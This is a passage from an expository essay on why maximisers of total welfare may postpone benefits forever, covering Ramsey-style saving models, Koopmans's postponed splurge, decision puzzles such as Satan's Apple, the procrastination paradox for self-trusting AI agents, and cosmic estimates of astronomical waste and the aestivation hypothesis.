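| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 60 | 26 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% | 2 | 80 |

These saving rates come from putting the three economists' values into a much simpler model than their own, and none of the three proposed them. China has saved 40% to 45% of its output in some years, but no country saves 67%. The encyclopedia calls 98% outlandish, especially because the formula gives the same rate however poor the society is. People who already live near subsistence could not survive on a fiftieth of what they produce.

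Even the 98% plan is worthwhile by the planner's own standard. People consume less than they could have for about 80 years, and everyone after that consumes more.

The formula breaks down if the planner keeps Stern's σ of 1 and stops discounting. It then gives a best saving rate of 100%, which leaves nothing to consume. Any lower rate eventually loses to a higher one. For example, the running total from saving 99% overtakes the total from saving 98% after about 2,800 years. A planner who moved from 98% to 99%, then to 99.9% and so on, would improve the plan each time, but consumption at any given date would shrink towards zero.

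A planner can also save too much while following the Ramsey Rule every year, because the rule fixes how fast consumption grows but not where it starts. With Cline's values, consumption should start at 33 units. If it starts at 20 and grows at the same 3.3%, shifting a little consumption between neighbouring years would not improve the plan, yet people consume less in every year than they could. Of the 2,000 units of capital the society began with, 800 pile up with their returns and never add to anyone's consumption. Economists rule out such paths with the transversality condition, which restricts the long-run value of capital. A planner needs it for the same reason that Kenny, with his giant loaf, needed to compare finished displays.

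### A cake that nobody can divide

Saving in these economies is tempting because capital grows, but the economist David Gale showed that a planner can lack a best plan even when nothing grows. In his example, a planner must divide a cake that never spoils or grows among endless generations. Each extra slice adds less welfare than the one before, so whenever one generation gets more than another, the planner can raise total welfare by moving some cake from the larger share to the smaller. Only an equal division could not be improved this way, but dividing a finite cake equally among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing, which is the worst possible division.

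Suppose the cake has 100 units and a generation's welfare is the square root of what it eats. Giving 1 unit to each of 100 generations produces 100 units of welfare. Giving a hundredth of a unit to each of 10,000 generations produces 1,000. The total keeps rising as the slices get thinner, but it is zero if no generation eats anything.

This planner saves the cake because there is always another generation to feed, not in order to have more later. If the planner knew which generation would be the last, it could solve the problem by dividing the cake equally among everyone who will ever live.

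### The postponed splurge

In *On the concept of optimal economic growth*, Tjalling Koopmans (1965) tested whether a planner can treat all generations fairly, using a model in which capital and population both grow. Suppose the population grows by 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years, and each worker's output is the square root of the capital he or she works with. Part of the output must be used to equip new workers. The table shows what is left to consume if capital per worker stays constant.

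| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Needed to equip new workers | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 625 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 900 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The highest consumption per person that can last comes at 625 units of capital per worker, which economists call the *golden rule* level. At 2,500 units each worker produces twice as much, but all of that output goes into equipping new workers.

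If the planner adds up welfare per head at each date, without discounting or weighting by population, the best path leads towards the golden rule. But this gives each person in a large generation less weight than each person in a small one. To count everyone equally, the planner has to multiply each generation's welfare per head by its size. As Koopmans noted, this has the same effect as a negative discount rate, because later generations are larger and so count for more.

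Suppose a million people are living at the golden rule, and each gives up one unit of consumption for a short time. The planner invests the million units. At the golden rule, extra capital earns 2% a year, the same as the growth rate of the population, so after 35 years both the investment and the population have doubled, and each of the two million people can have one extra unit. Each person gains about as much as each saver lost, but twice as many people gain.

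If the planner waits another 35 years, four million people can each have an extra unit, and after a further 35 years, eight million can. Koopmans concluded that a further delay always raises the total. The falling value of extra consumption doesn't remove the gain from waiting, because the planner gives one unit each to more people instead of giving anyone a large amount.

Koopmans also proved that the possible totals have no upper limit. For any number, however large, some path will eventually be ahead of the golden rule by more than that number. So the planner has no best path to find, because for every path there is a better one.

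Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, gives the planner a last date, after which nothing counts. A best path then exists, on which people build up capital and later consume all of it in a splurge. If the last date is later, people consume less at the start and build up more capital before the splurge. As the last date is moved back without limit, the best path approaches one on which people save everything. In the economy shown in the table, capital rises towards 2,500 units per worker and nobody consumes anything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

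As with the doubling fund, only a planner who delays forever ends up with nothing. A planner who eventually allows the splurge does better than one who stays at the golden rule, so a long delay need not be a mistake.

### When diminishing returns are enough

Waiting looked attractive in the doubling fund partly because each unit of spending always bought one unit of welfare. Suppose instead that welfare in each period is the square root of spending. With 100 units and three periods, spending everything at the end produces √400 = 20 units of welfare. The best plan spends about 14 units in period 1, 57 in period 2 and 229 in period 3, and produces about 26.5. The agent still spends more in later periods, because unspent money doubles each period, but it spends something in every period.

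This moderation disappears as the number of periods grows. With ten periods, the best plan is to spend about a tenth of a unit in period 1, and with twenty, about a ten-thousandth. If there is no last period, there is no best plan. Square roots grow slowly but have no upper limit, so a large enough amount later always justifies giving up a little more now.

The result can change if welfare has a maximum. Suppose welfare in each period falls short of the maximum by 1 divided by the amount spent, so that spending 1 unit leaves a shortfall of 1 and spending 100 units leaves a shortfall of 0.01. The agent then does best by spending about 29% of the fund in every period, even if there are endless periods and the agent doesn't discount. The agent spends 29 units, then 41, then 59 and so on. Once people are close to the maximum, a larger fund can add very little, so it isn't worth making anyone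 wait for it.

A maximiser of total welfare can't choose whether welfare has a ceiling, because that is a fact about the people whose welfare it is, or at least about how the objective measures it. Economists who set policy have more freedom, because they often use σ to express how much they dislike inequality between generations. *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000) shows how much depends on that choice. In its example, two generations share 2 units, and each unit the first generation saves becomes 4 for the second. Consuming 1 unit and then 4 is best if welfare is the square root of consumption and the second generation's welfare counts half as much as the first's. It is also best if both generations count equally and welfare is the logarithm of consumption.

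Asheim and Buchholz prove that, in three common kinds of economy, any consumption path that wastes nothing and never falls is the best undiscounted path for some welfare function. People who complain that treating generations equally requires excessive saving may therefore be objecting to a particular welfare function.

### The chance that there is no later

Delay is less attractive if the future might not arrive. Suppose the fund and everyone who could benefit from it survive each period with probability p. If welfare is the amount spent, this risk has the same effect as discounting, and waiting increases expected welfare only if 2p exceeds 1. With a 60% chance of survival each period, 2p is 1.2, so the agent would still wait for ever.

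The same danger discourages waiting more when spending has diminishing returns. If welfare is the square root of spending, a best plan exists whenever p, the chance of survival, is below about 0.71. At a 60% chance of survival, the danger and the diminishing returns together stop the agent from putting off spending forever, though neither would do so alone. The agent then spends 28% of the fund in each period that it reaches.

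In models with continuous time, the yearly chance of extinction acts as a discount rate. The planner still values a later person's welfare as much as anyone's and gives it less weight only because that person may never exist. A maximiser of expected total welfare can therefore discount in this way without changing its objective.

*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) gives two conditions under which the expected total makes sense. The expected number of people who will ever live must be finite, and each person's welfare must lie between a floor and a ceiling. If both conditions hold, no plan can have an infinite expected total, and the gain from a splurge eventually shrinks towards zero as it is put off, because so few people can be expected to be alive to enjoy it.

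In Koopmans's economy, the expected number of people who will ever live is finite only if the risk of extinction outpaces population growth. If the population grows by 2% a year and the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the expected number of people alive still grows by about 1.9% a year, so the expected number who will ever live is infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues think it plausible that the world's population will eventually stabilise, in which case any constant risk would make that number finite. A risk of 0.1% a year would give a stable population an expected future of 1,000 years.

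Even then, the best plan may require very high saving. The 98% saving rate in the earlier table already includes a discount rate of 0.1%, which Stern used to allow for the risk of extinction. Allowing for that risk means that a best plan exists, but it still leaves the first generation only 2% of its output to consume.

### Changing what the planner counts

Many economists instead discount later welfare simply because it comes later. At 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for about half as much as an identical life that starts today. Chichilnisky and colleagues distinguish two arguments for discounting that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave and that he credited to Koopmans. The "strong" argument is that refusing to discount leads to a contradiction, and the "weak" one is that refusing requires unacceptable sacrifices from people alive now.

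The strong argument relies on a theorem about rankings of endless streams of welfare. Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that no numerical measure can give all generations equal weight if small changes to a stream make only small changes to its value, and a stream is better whenever some generation gains and none loses. Arrow illustrated the problem with a society that gets the same amount of perishable goods every year. Only the first generation can make an investment, which yields a small amount for every later generation for ever. However much it invests, short of its whole income, investing more would be better, because infinitely many people gain from each extra unit.

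In Arrow's case, unlike Koopmans's splurge, the benefits arrive, and every generation after the first enjoys them. The first generation suffers a loss that almost anyone would call unfair, but the total rises as intended.

A high enough discount rate prevents both outcomes, but it can harm later generations. Ramsey worked out that people who discount at a higher rate than capital earns run down their capital and borrow as much as they can, until their consumption falls to bare subsistence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result for an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil. Consumption on the best path eventually declines to zero if the discount rate is constant and positive, but it can grow for ever without discounting. Planners who want to maximise the undiscounted total can therefore undermine that end by choosing according to a discounted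 one, just as they can by saving endlessly.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected the idea that a higher total could justify large sacrifices by early and poor generations. He also didn't want to maximise the welfare of the worst-off generation, which in the doubling fund would mean spending 50 units every period and never building anything up. Under his *just savings principle*, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to. Each generation saves what it would have wanted earlier ones to save, and the duty to build up more wealth ends once society can securely maintain just institutions. A planner who cared only about the total would have no reason to stop there. If maintaining just institutions took a fund of 800 units, early generations would let the fund double three times, and each later one could spend 400 and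 leave the fund as large as it found it.

Shiell has a narrower proposal for Koopmans's economy, where people save too much because they are saving for a splurge, after which consumption has to fall. Shiell therefore bars any path on which consumption ever falls. On the best remaining path, consumption rises to the golden-rule level and stays there, even though the planner counts every person equally and doesn't discount. Early generations agree to build up capital, and in return later ones agree not to consume more than the golden rule allows.

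Shiell's bar works because the golden rule is the highest level of consumption that can last, but the doubling fund has no such level. An agent can wait for any number of periods and then spend half the fund in each period for ever, without its spending ever falling. Each extra period of waiting doubles the amount it can spend in every period after that, so Shiell's bar would leave this agent waiting for ever.

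Shiell also proposes an objective that treats consumption above the golden-rule level as a loss. This would remove the planner's reason to save for a splurge, but the planner would no longer be maximising total welfare, because it would turn down extra welfare for some people even if nobody else were worse off.

### The assumptions behind endless saving

In the simple economy, a best plan exists exactly when the saving formula gives a rate below 100%, which requires δ to be greater than (1 − σ)μ. With a 5% return and a σ of 0, which means that extra consumption never loses its value, the planner needs a discount rate above 5%. With a σ of 0.5 the rate must be above 2.5%, and with a σ of 1 any positive rate is enough. If σ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit and the planner doesn't need to discount. Nordhaus and Stern both chose a σ of 1, which is on the boundary, so lowering δ from 0.1%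 to zero changes the result from a plan with a very high saving rate to no best plan.

The condition holds only if the return on capital stays at 5% forever, however much capital people accumulate. Koopmans's economy doesn't need this assumption. Each worker's capital has diminishing returns, but the number of workers grows without limit, so there are always more people for new capital to equip. Koopmans acknowledged that this ruled out any shortage of resources. The economist Robert Dorfman, commenting on the paper, noted that it left out land. If land is fixed, at some point more workers with more machines will produce less per person, and a unit that one generation gives up can no longer become a unit for everyone in a much larger later generation.

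Koopmans thought that planners should work out what a principle implies in a particular economy before they commit to it, not that they should always discount. Otherwise, he thought, they might spend their time looking for "a nonexistent optimum". An agent with a fixed objective can't follow this advice in full. It can discover that no plan is best and settle for a good one, but it can't change its objective in response.

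Ramsey also assumed that every generation would have the same motives, so that none would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. This assumption protects the plan in his own community, because a selfish generation would keep everyone after it further from bliss. In Koopmans's economy, where each generation would otherwise save everything for later consumption, a selfish generation would at least consume the savings, and total welfare would be higher than if everyone had kept to the plan.

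## Decision puzzles in which waiting is always better

In Koopmans's economy, a planner has no best plan because a later burst of consumption always beats an earlier one. Decision theorists study the same difficulty in puzzles that leave out capital and population growth. The agent in these puzzles knows its situation and makes choices that each look right, yet it ends up with nothing or worse. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent has made a mistake.

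### Wine, Hell and a charitable trust

The philosopher John Pollock published one of the simplest of these puzzles in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Whichever day the owner drinks it, the wine would have been better a day later, and an owner who always waits never tastes it.

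Waiting can improve the wine every day even if its quality has an upper limit. Suppose its quality after *t* days is 1 − 1/2^*t*, which is 0.5 after one day, 0.75 after two, and always below 1. An owner who drinks it after ten days misses less than a thousandth of a unit. If its quality after *t* days is *t* instead, no day is close to optimal, because waiting as long again would double the quality.

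In a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped", waiting is also painful. Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell, after which he would return to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening God offers to add two days in Heaven if Donald first spends one more day in Hell, and Donald accepts for the same reason. God repeats the offer every evening, and Donald never leaves Hell.

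The table counts a day in Heaven as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0.

| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All | Endless | 0 | Falls without limit |

Landesman's charitable trust is the version closest to the situation of someone who wants to maximise total welfare. The trust's money earns compound interest, and there are always people who need help. Suppose the trust has £1 million, earns 5% a year after inflation and can help one person for every £1,000. It could help 1,000 people today, about 131,500 in 100 years or about 138,000 in 101 years. Landesman calls this a "frustrating dilemma" for altruistic maximisers. The dilemma arises only if the cost of helping someone rises more slowly than the fund grows. If that cost also rose by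 5% a year, the trust could help 1,000 people whenever it spent the money, so there would be no benefit in waiting.

### The value at the limit

As with the doubling fund, the plans in each puzzle get better the later they stop, but never stopping, which is the *limit* of those plans, is worth zero or worse. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this "discontinuity at infinity".

The same thing can happen within an hour. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank gives Donald ten numbered roubles at 12:00 on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It repeats the offer with ten new roubles at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before 1:00. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, yet at 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble 1 at the first offer, rouble 2 at the second, and so on for every rouble he received.

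If Donald had instead burned the highest-numbered rouble in each new batch, his pile would have been the same size after every offer, but he would have had infinitely many roubles at 1:00. So the size of the pile after each offer does not determine what he has at the end, and an agent that checks only whether each step leaves it better off can miss this.

### Foreseeing one's own choices

Arntzenius and colleagues first point out that Donald judges each offer by itself, without considering which later offers he will accept. If he accepts infinitely many later offers, he ends up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first.

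The owner of the wine makes a similar mistake if he assumes he will drink it eventually. Waiting today is right only if he will drink it on a later day; otherwise, he should drink it now.

Suppose he can foresee his own choices, and that he would drink the wine on day 10. Drinking it then is right only if he would never drink it later. But if he still had the wine on day 11, he would know that he was never going to drink it after that, so he would drink it that day. He should therefore wait on day 10. The same reasoning rules out every other day, so he never drinks the wine, in which case he should drink it today. So no forecast of his behaviour can be accurate if he makes the best choice every day.

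Arntzenius and colleagues designed a harder puzzle, "Satan's Apple", in which each choice is right whatever the agent does later. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns numerical values to the outcomes. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the size of the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece Eve eats is worth its size to her. If she eats infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 units.

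Taking the first piece gains Eve half a unit whatever else she does. She has to leave the Garden only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and one piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had taken only the first ten. She can foresee this, but refusing the piece in front of her would not change what she does with the rest.

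The argument fails if the apple has finitely many pieces. If there were a thousand and Eve had to leave the Garden only if she took them all, then once she had taken 999, taking the last one would force her to leave. With infinitely many pieces, no single piece determines whether she has to leave.

### Binding

Arntzenius and colleagues answer that Eve needs a way to *bind* herself, or make a commitment she cannot later undo. She could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no others. There is no best commitment, because committing to one more piece would always be slightly better, but any of them would be far better than −9.

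Merely intending to stop after a million pieces would not help Eve, because she would still gain by taking the next piece when Satan offered it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she cannot bind herself, and knows that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and care only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. None of the advisers makes a mistake, but they cannot coordinate.

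Eve's commitment has to be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Jamie Dreier, note that even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece would ruin her if the chances were independent. She would slip about once in every ten million pieces, and the pieces never run out, so she would be certain to take infinitely many. The wine's owner doesn't need as strong a commitment, because he only has to drink the bottle once. The founders of a charitable trust can write a closing date into its deed, as some real founders have done.

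Sometimes a plain intention is enough. In another of the paper's examples, Fred says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he has no reason to prefer either, and he happens to say "0" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues think Fred was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1". Unlike Eve, he would never have had a reason to abandon his plan.

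Meacham rejects the defence that Eve's only problem is her inability to bind herself, because it amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. Omniscience would also help people make better choices, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who lack it. Meacham also describes a rule, *cohesive decision theory*, that would save Eve without giving her any new ability. Under this rule, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start if it could have. If Eve would have bound herself to take the first 100 pieces, she refuses the 101st, even though taking it would gain her a little.

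This rule can also lead to bad choices. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best plan would be to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. Arntzenius and colleagues object more generally to judging whole series of choices. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, and they doubt that a rule about the series could motivate someone making a single choice.

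Whether or not Eve is irrational, she undermines her own end. Her beliefs are true, and she could have finished with 0 by refusing every piece, even without the power to bind herself. This limits the argument that a maximiser will avoid ruin because it compares whole plans. Eve would avoid ruin if she chose a whole plan once and kept to it. But when she decides about one piece at a time, she compares only the outcomes that her present choice can change. If she could choose her decision rule in advance, she would have reason to choose one like Meacham's, just as Railton's hedonist has reason to stop thinking about happiness.

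### Settling for enough

A *satisficing* agent, which accepts any result that is good enough instead of trying to get the most it can, may still wait forever. In Vallentyne's version of the puzzle, an agent can produce value only once: one unit at time 1, two at time 2 and so on. If 100 units is enough, a satisficing agent may stop at time 100. But as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, it may also postpone, because it could still produce more than 100 units later. This is true at every later time too, so it may keep postponing and never produce anything. An agent that insists on getting close to the best result has to wait, because it could always produce far more later.

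Vallentyne's solution is to judge strategies instead of single acts. Producing value at time 150 is a good enough strategy, but never producing any is not. The entry acknowledges that this raises the question of whether an act can be right because of the rule it follows rather than because of its own results.

The agent must also keep to the strategy it chooses. At time 150 it could switch to producing value at time 300, which would also be good enough, and at time 300 it could switch again. If it kept switching, every strategy it adopted would be permissible, but it would never produce anything. Choosing a strategy therefore helps only if the agent cannot switch later, or follows a rule like Meacham's that forbids switching.

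Leaving the decision to chance runs into the same problem. Suppose the owner of the 100-unit doubling fund flips a coin each period and spends everything the first time it lands heads. The owner has a one-in-two chance of spending 100 units, a one-in-four chance of spending 200, a one-in-eight chance of spending 400 and so on. Each possibility adds 50 units to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite, even though the chance of still waiting after 20 flips is only about one in a million. But when the coin lands heads, the owner holds a finite sum and could flip again for an infinite expected total, so an owner who maximises expected value would not spend it.

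### Objectives that prevent the puzzle

Capping the objective is not enough to prevent endless waiting. Eve can never get more than 1 unit from the apple, and in the first version of the wine puzzle, the wine's quality never reaches 1.

An agent with finitely many options at each step has at least one best plan if its objective is *continuous*, meaning that choices far enough in the future can change the objective's value only slightly. Suppose the wine's quality after *t* days is *t*, and its owner discounts pleasure by 10% for each day of delay. The wine's value to him now is *t* × 0.9^*t*, which is highest on days 9 and 10, at about 3.5. Drinking it after 100 days would be worth less than 0.003, and never drinking it is worth 0, so the value no longer drops suddenly at the limit. A steady risk of extinction can have the same effect as discounting, including in models of saving. Neither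 discounting nor extinction risk helps if the payoff grows too quickly, as in the doubling fund when the agent discounts only a little.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to rule out objectives without a ceiling. They imagine a man called Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but a ceiling would rule them out, because a tiny enough chance of even the best possible life would be worth less than the dollar. A continuous objective also has the odd implication that a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some very long time and then ends is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

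### What the puzzles imply about rationality

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek use Eve's case to question a common test of whether preferences are rational. Gustafsson describes the test in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with A, she will trade it for C and then trade C for B. She will then pay a small fee to trade B for A, which leaves her with what she started with, but less money. Many philosophers conclude that such preferences are irrational.

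Eve's preferences aren't circular like this. She prefers one piece to none, two pieces to one, and so on, and she prefers none to all of them. But suppose Satan charges her a tenth of the value of each piece as he offers it. She pays 0.1 units in total and ends up with every piece. She would then pay another small fee to go back to having none, where she began. Bartha and his co-authors conclude that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because someone can exploit Eve even though nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences.

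They also consider whether Eve could avoid the loss by thinking about what she is likely to do. In their model, she becomes more inclined to refuse a piece when she thinks taking it makes her likely to take them all. Her expectations settle only when she is certain, for every piece, whether she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. For example, she might be certain that she would refuse piece 50, and so feel safe taking the first 49. But once she has taken those, taking piece 50 would be better for her, and she still expects to refuse it only because, in the model, she never revises a certainty.

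### The procrastination paradox

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, found a different kind of endless delay while studying AI systems that modify themselves or build successors. A successor may be more intelligent than the system that builds it, so the builder can't predict everything it will do. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve building other agents much like themselves. In work of this kind, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe or serves its goal, so it needs a reason to trust its successor's proofs.

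Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that if a formal system can prove the statement "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. For this reason, an agent cannot fully trust a successor that reasons with the same system. Researchers call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

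Some designs get round the obstacle by letting each agent trust the next, but trust of this kind can also go wrong. Imagine an endless series of agents, one for each minute, that all want someone to press a button at least once. They don't care when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that someone will press it later. The first agent reasons as follows:

1. The next agent will act only if it has proved that its action will lead to someone pressing the button.
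2. Anything the next agent proves is true.
3. Therefore, if the first agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it later.
4. The first agent can therefore leave it alone.

Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent relies on the next, and no agent has any other reason to believe that someone will press it. If there were only 100 agents, the last would have nobody to rely on and would press the button, so the other 99 would have been right to wait.

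No agent ever finds out that it is wrong, because even a million minutes without a press don't contradict the belief that someone will eventually press the button. In logicians' terms, the agents' reasoning can be *consistent*, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, but it isn't *sound*, because it proves something false.

This failure differs from the wine owner's. His wine is always better if he waits another day, so he would have no best day to drink it even if he knew every fact about it. The agents do have a best plan, because pressing the button in the first minute would fully achieve their goal. They fail because they trust their own way of reasoning too much and so believe something false. They need better reasoning rather than a different objective or a way to commit themselves to a plan.

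*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed in a model based on formal logic that simple designs can let an agent put off an important task forever. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a post about a workshop at the institute, researchers had by then found designs that avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. One, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust copies of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. A commenter on the post argued that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent should have done the checking itself.

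Researchers have reproduced the paradox without relying on proofs, by using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program consults the oracle. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and otherwise may either press it or not.

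The oracle must then give a probability of 1 that the first agent or a later one will press the button. If that probability were lower, the probability of a later agent pressing it would also be below 1, so the first agent would have to press it, which would make the probability 1. The same argument applies from each later agent onwards, so every agent is free to leave the button alone. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent with one another even if nobody ever presses the button.

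Using probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. But *Vingean Reflection* notes that an earlier system, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano designed to reason about its own probabilities, is subject to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox.

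The agents with the oracle can leave the button unpressed because being certain that someone will press it later is as good to them as pressing it now. If an agent thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that no later agent would press it, pressing it now would be better. An agent would also press it at once if it valued a press 10% less for each minute of delay, because a press now would be worth 1 and a later one at most 0.9.

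## Calculations for a welfare maximiser with cosmic resources

The agents in the decision puzzles have endless time, but the real universe holds a limited, though very large, amount of usable matter and energy. Researchers have estimated how much a civilisation could reach and what it could do with those resources. Their estimates indicate roughly how long someone who wants to maximise total welfare should gather resources, or leave them unused, before turning them into good lives.

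### The cost of a second's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). With enough computers around it, each star could power about 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also estimated that if 10 billion biological humans lived around each star instead, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives per second.

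Bostrom concluded that a maximiser of total welfare should put safety first, although these numbers seem to imply that it should hurry. His reason was that a delay loses a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a settled future would last a billion years, settling ten million years late would lose 1% of it. A rise of one percentage point in the chance that nobody ever settles would lose the same amount in expectation. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that later writers often use that phrase for the loss from failing ever to settle.

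An example shows how long such caution could last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that settling space goes fatally wrong, each century of preparation halves that chance, and nothing else threatens humanity. With a billion years at stake, another year of preparation is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. This holds for about 1,900 years, a tiny fraction of the time available.

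The answer changes if staying on Earth is also dangerous. Suppose humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until it settles elsewhere. A year of preparation then reduces the expected value of the future by 0.1% but lowers the other risk by only 0.07 percentage points, so humanity should leave at once.

A maximiser of total welfare would choose safety over speed even if everyone alive today, including those who prepared, died of old age before seeing any benefit. Bostrom notes that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has more reason to want speed, since rapid progress might let some of them live long enough to benefit.

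### Waiting for a colder universe

Bostrom regards starlight that falls on empty planets as wasted. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculated in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that using energy today could waste far more than that. To explain why nobody has seen any aliens, they suggested that advanced civilisations might be *aestivating*, or sleeping through the universe's warm period as some animals sleep through the summer.

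Their argument starts from the cost of erasing information. To reset one bit of memory, a computer has to push some disorder into its surroundings as heat. According to Landauer's principle, this takes at least the energy

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), k is a physical constant and ln 2 is about 0.69. Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Computers can avoid most erasures by working in steps that can be undone, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory.

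Radiation left over from the early universe now keeps empty space at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, this temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years and then level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The same amount of energy will then allow about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as it does now. Sandberg and colleagues point out that Earth's mass, converted into energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

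A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could later convert the rest into energy would lose little fuel in the meantime. But the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of its reach. Its best plan would therefore be to claim as much matter as possible early and use it late. It might control many galaxies for more than a trillion years while creating almost no welfare.

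This is like the doubling fund, except that the doubling stops. The value of the civilisation's energy doubles about once every 14 billion years, roughly a hundred times in all. After that, waiting for a lower temperature gains nothing, so the civilisation would spend its energy, whereas Koopmans's planner postpones spending forever. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might start sooner, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature is 10⁻⁸ kelvin and further cooling may no longer make errors much rarer. By then its energy would go about 300 million times as far as it does now.

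The civilisation should also use its energy slowly, because fast computing warms it up. Until it is nearly as cool as its surroundings, cutting its power use to a sixteenth doubles the total computation it gets from a fixed store of energy. At the slowest pace Sandberg and colleagues consider, the heat from each erasure takes 100 quadrillion years to dissipate. In their model, going slower always increases the total, so there is no best pace, but the total has an upper limit and any sufficiently slow pace gets close to it.

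Such a long wait has to be extremely safe. As with the fund, the chance of surviving each doubling must be more than one half, which here means a constant risk of less than about one in 20 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues think an advanced civilisation could reduce its risks to a very low level and protect its equipment with many backup copies. They also assume that it can guard its territory and stop its own members from starting early. They acknowledge that the argument fails if a civilisation can produce value from energy without computing.

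### Where the disorder goes

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but deny that a civilisation needs to wait. They argue that Sandberg and colleagues assumed, without saying so, that a computer must send its disorder into the cosmic background radiation. In that case, the temperature of the radiation would determine how much energy it takes to erase a bit. But the universe is full of matter at different temperatures, which can absorb disorder until those temperatures even out.

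The resource that matters is then *negentropy*, the gap between how disordered something is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any time. If a store of matter holds 30 bits of disorder and can hold at most 100, the agent can use it to erase 70 bits of memory, either today or in a trillion years.

A civilisation could use this resource by running an engine on the heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one. The engine would clear the computer's memory and move the disorder into the cold object, so none of it would have to reach the background radiation. The civilisation could therefore start computing at once without reducing what it could do later.

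According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting pays only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. The only difference left is then between its own matter and the cooling background. They calculate that it can use this difference to erase

N = (C / k ln 2) × (R − 1 − ln R)

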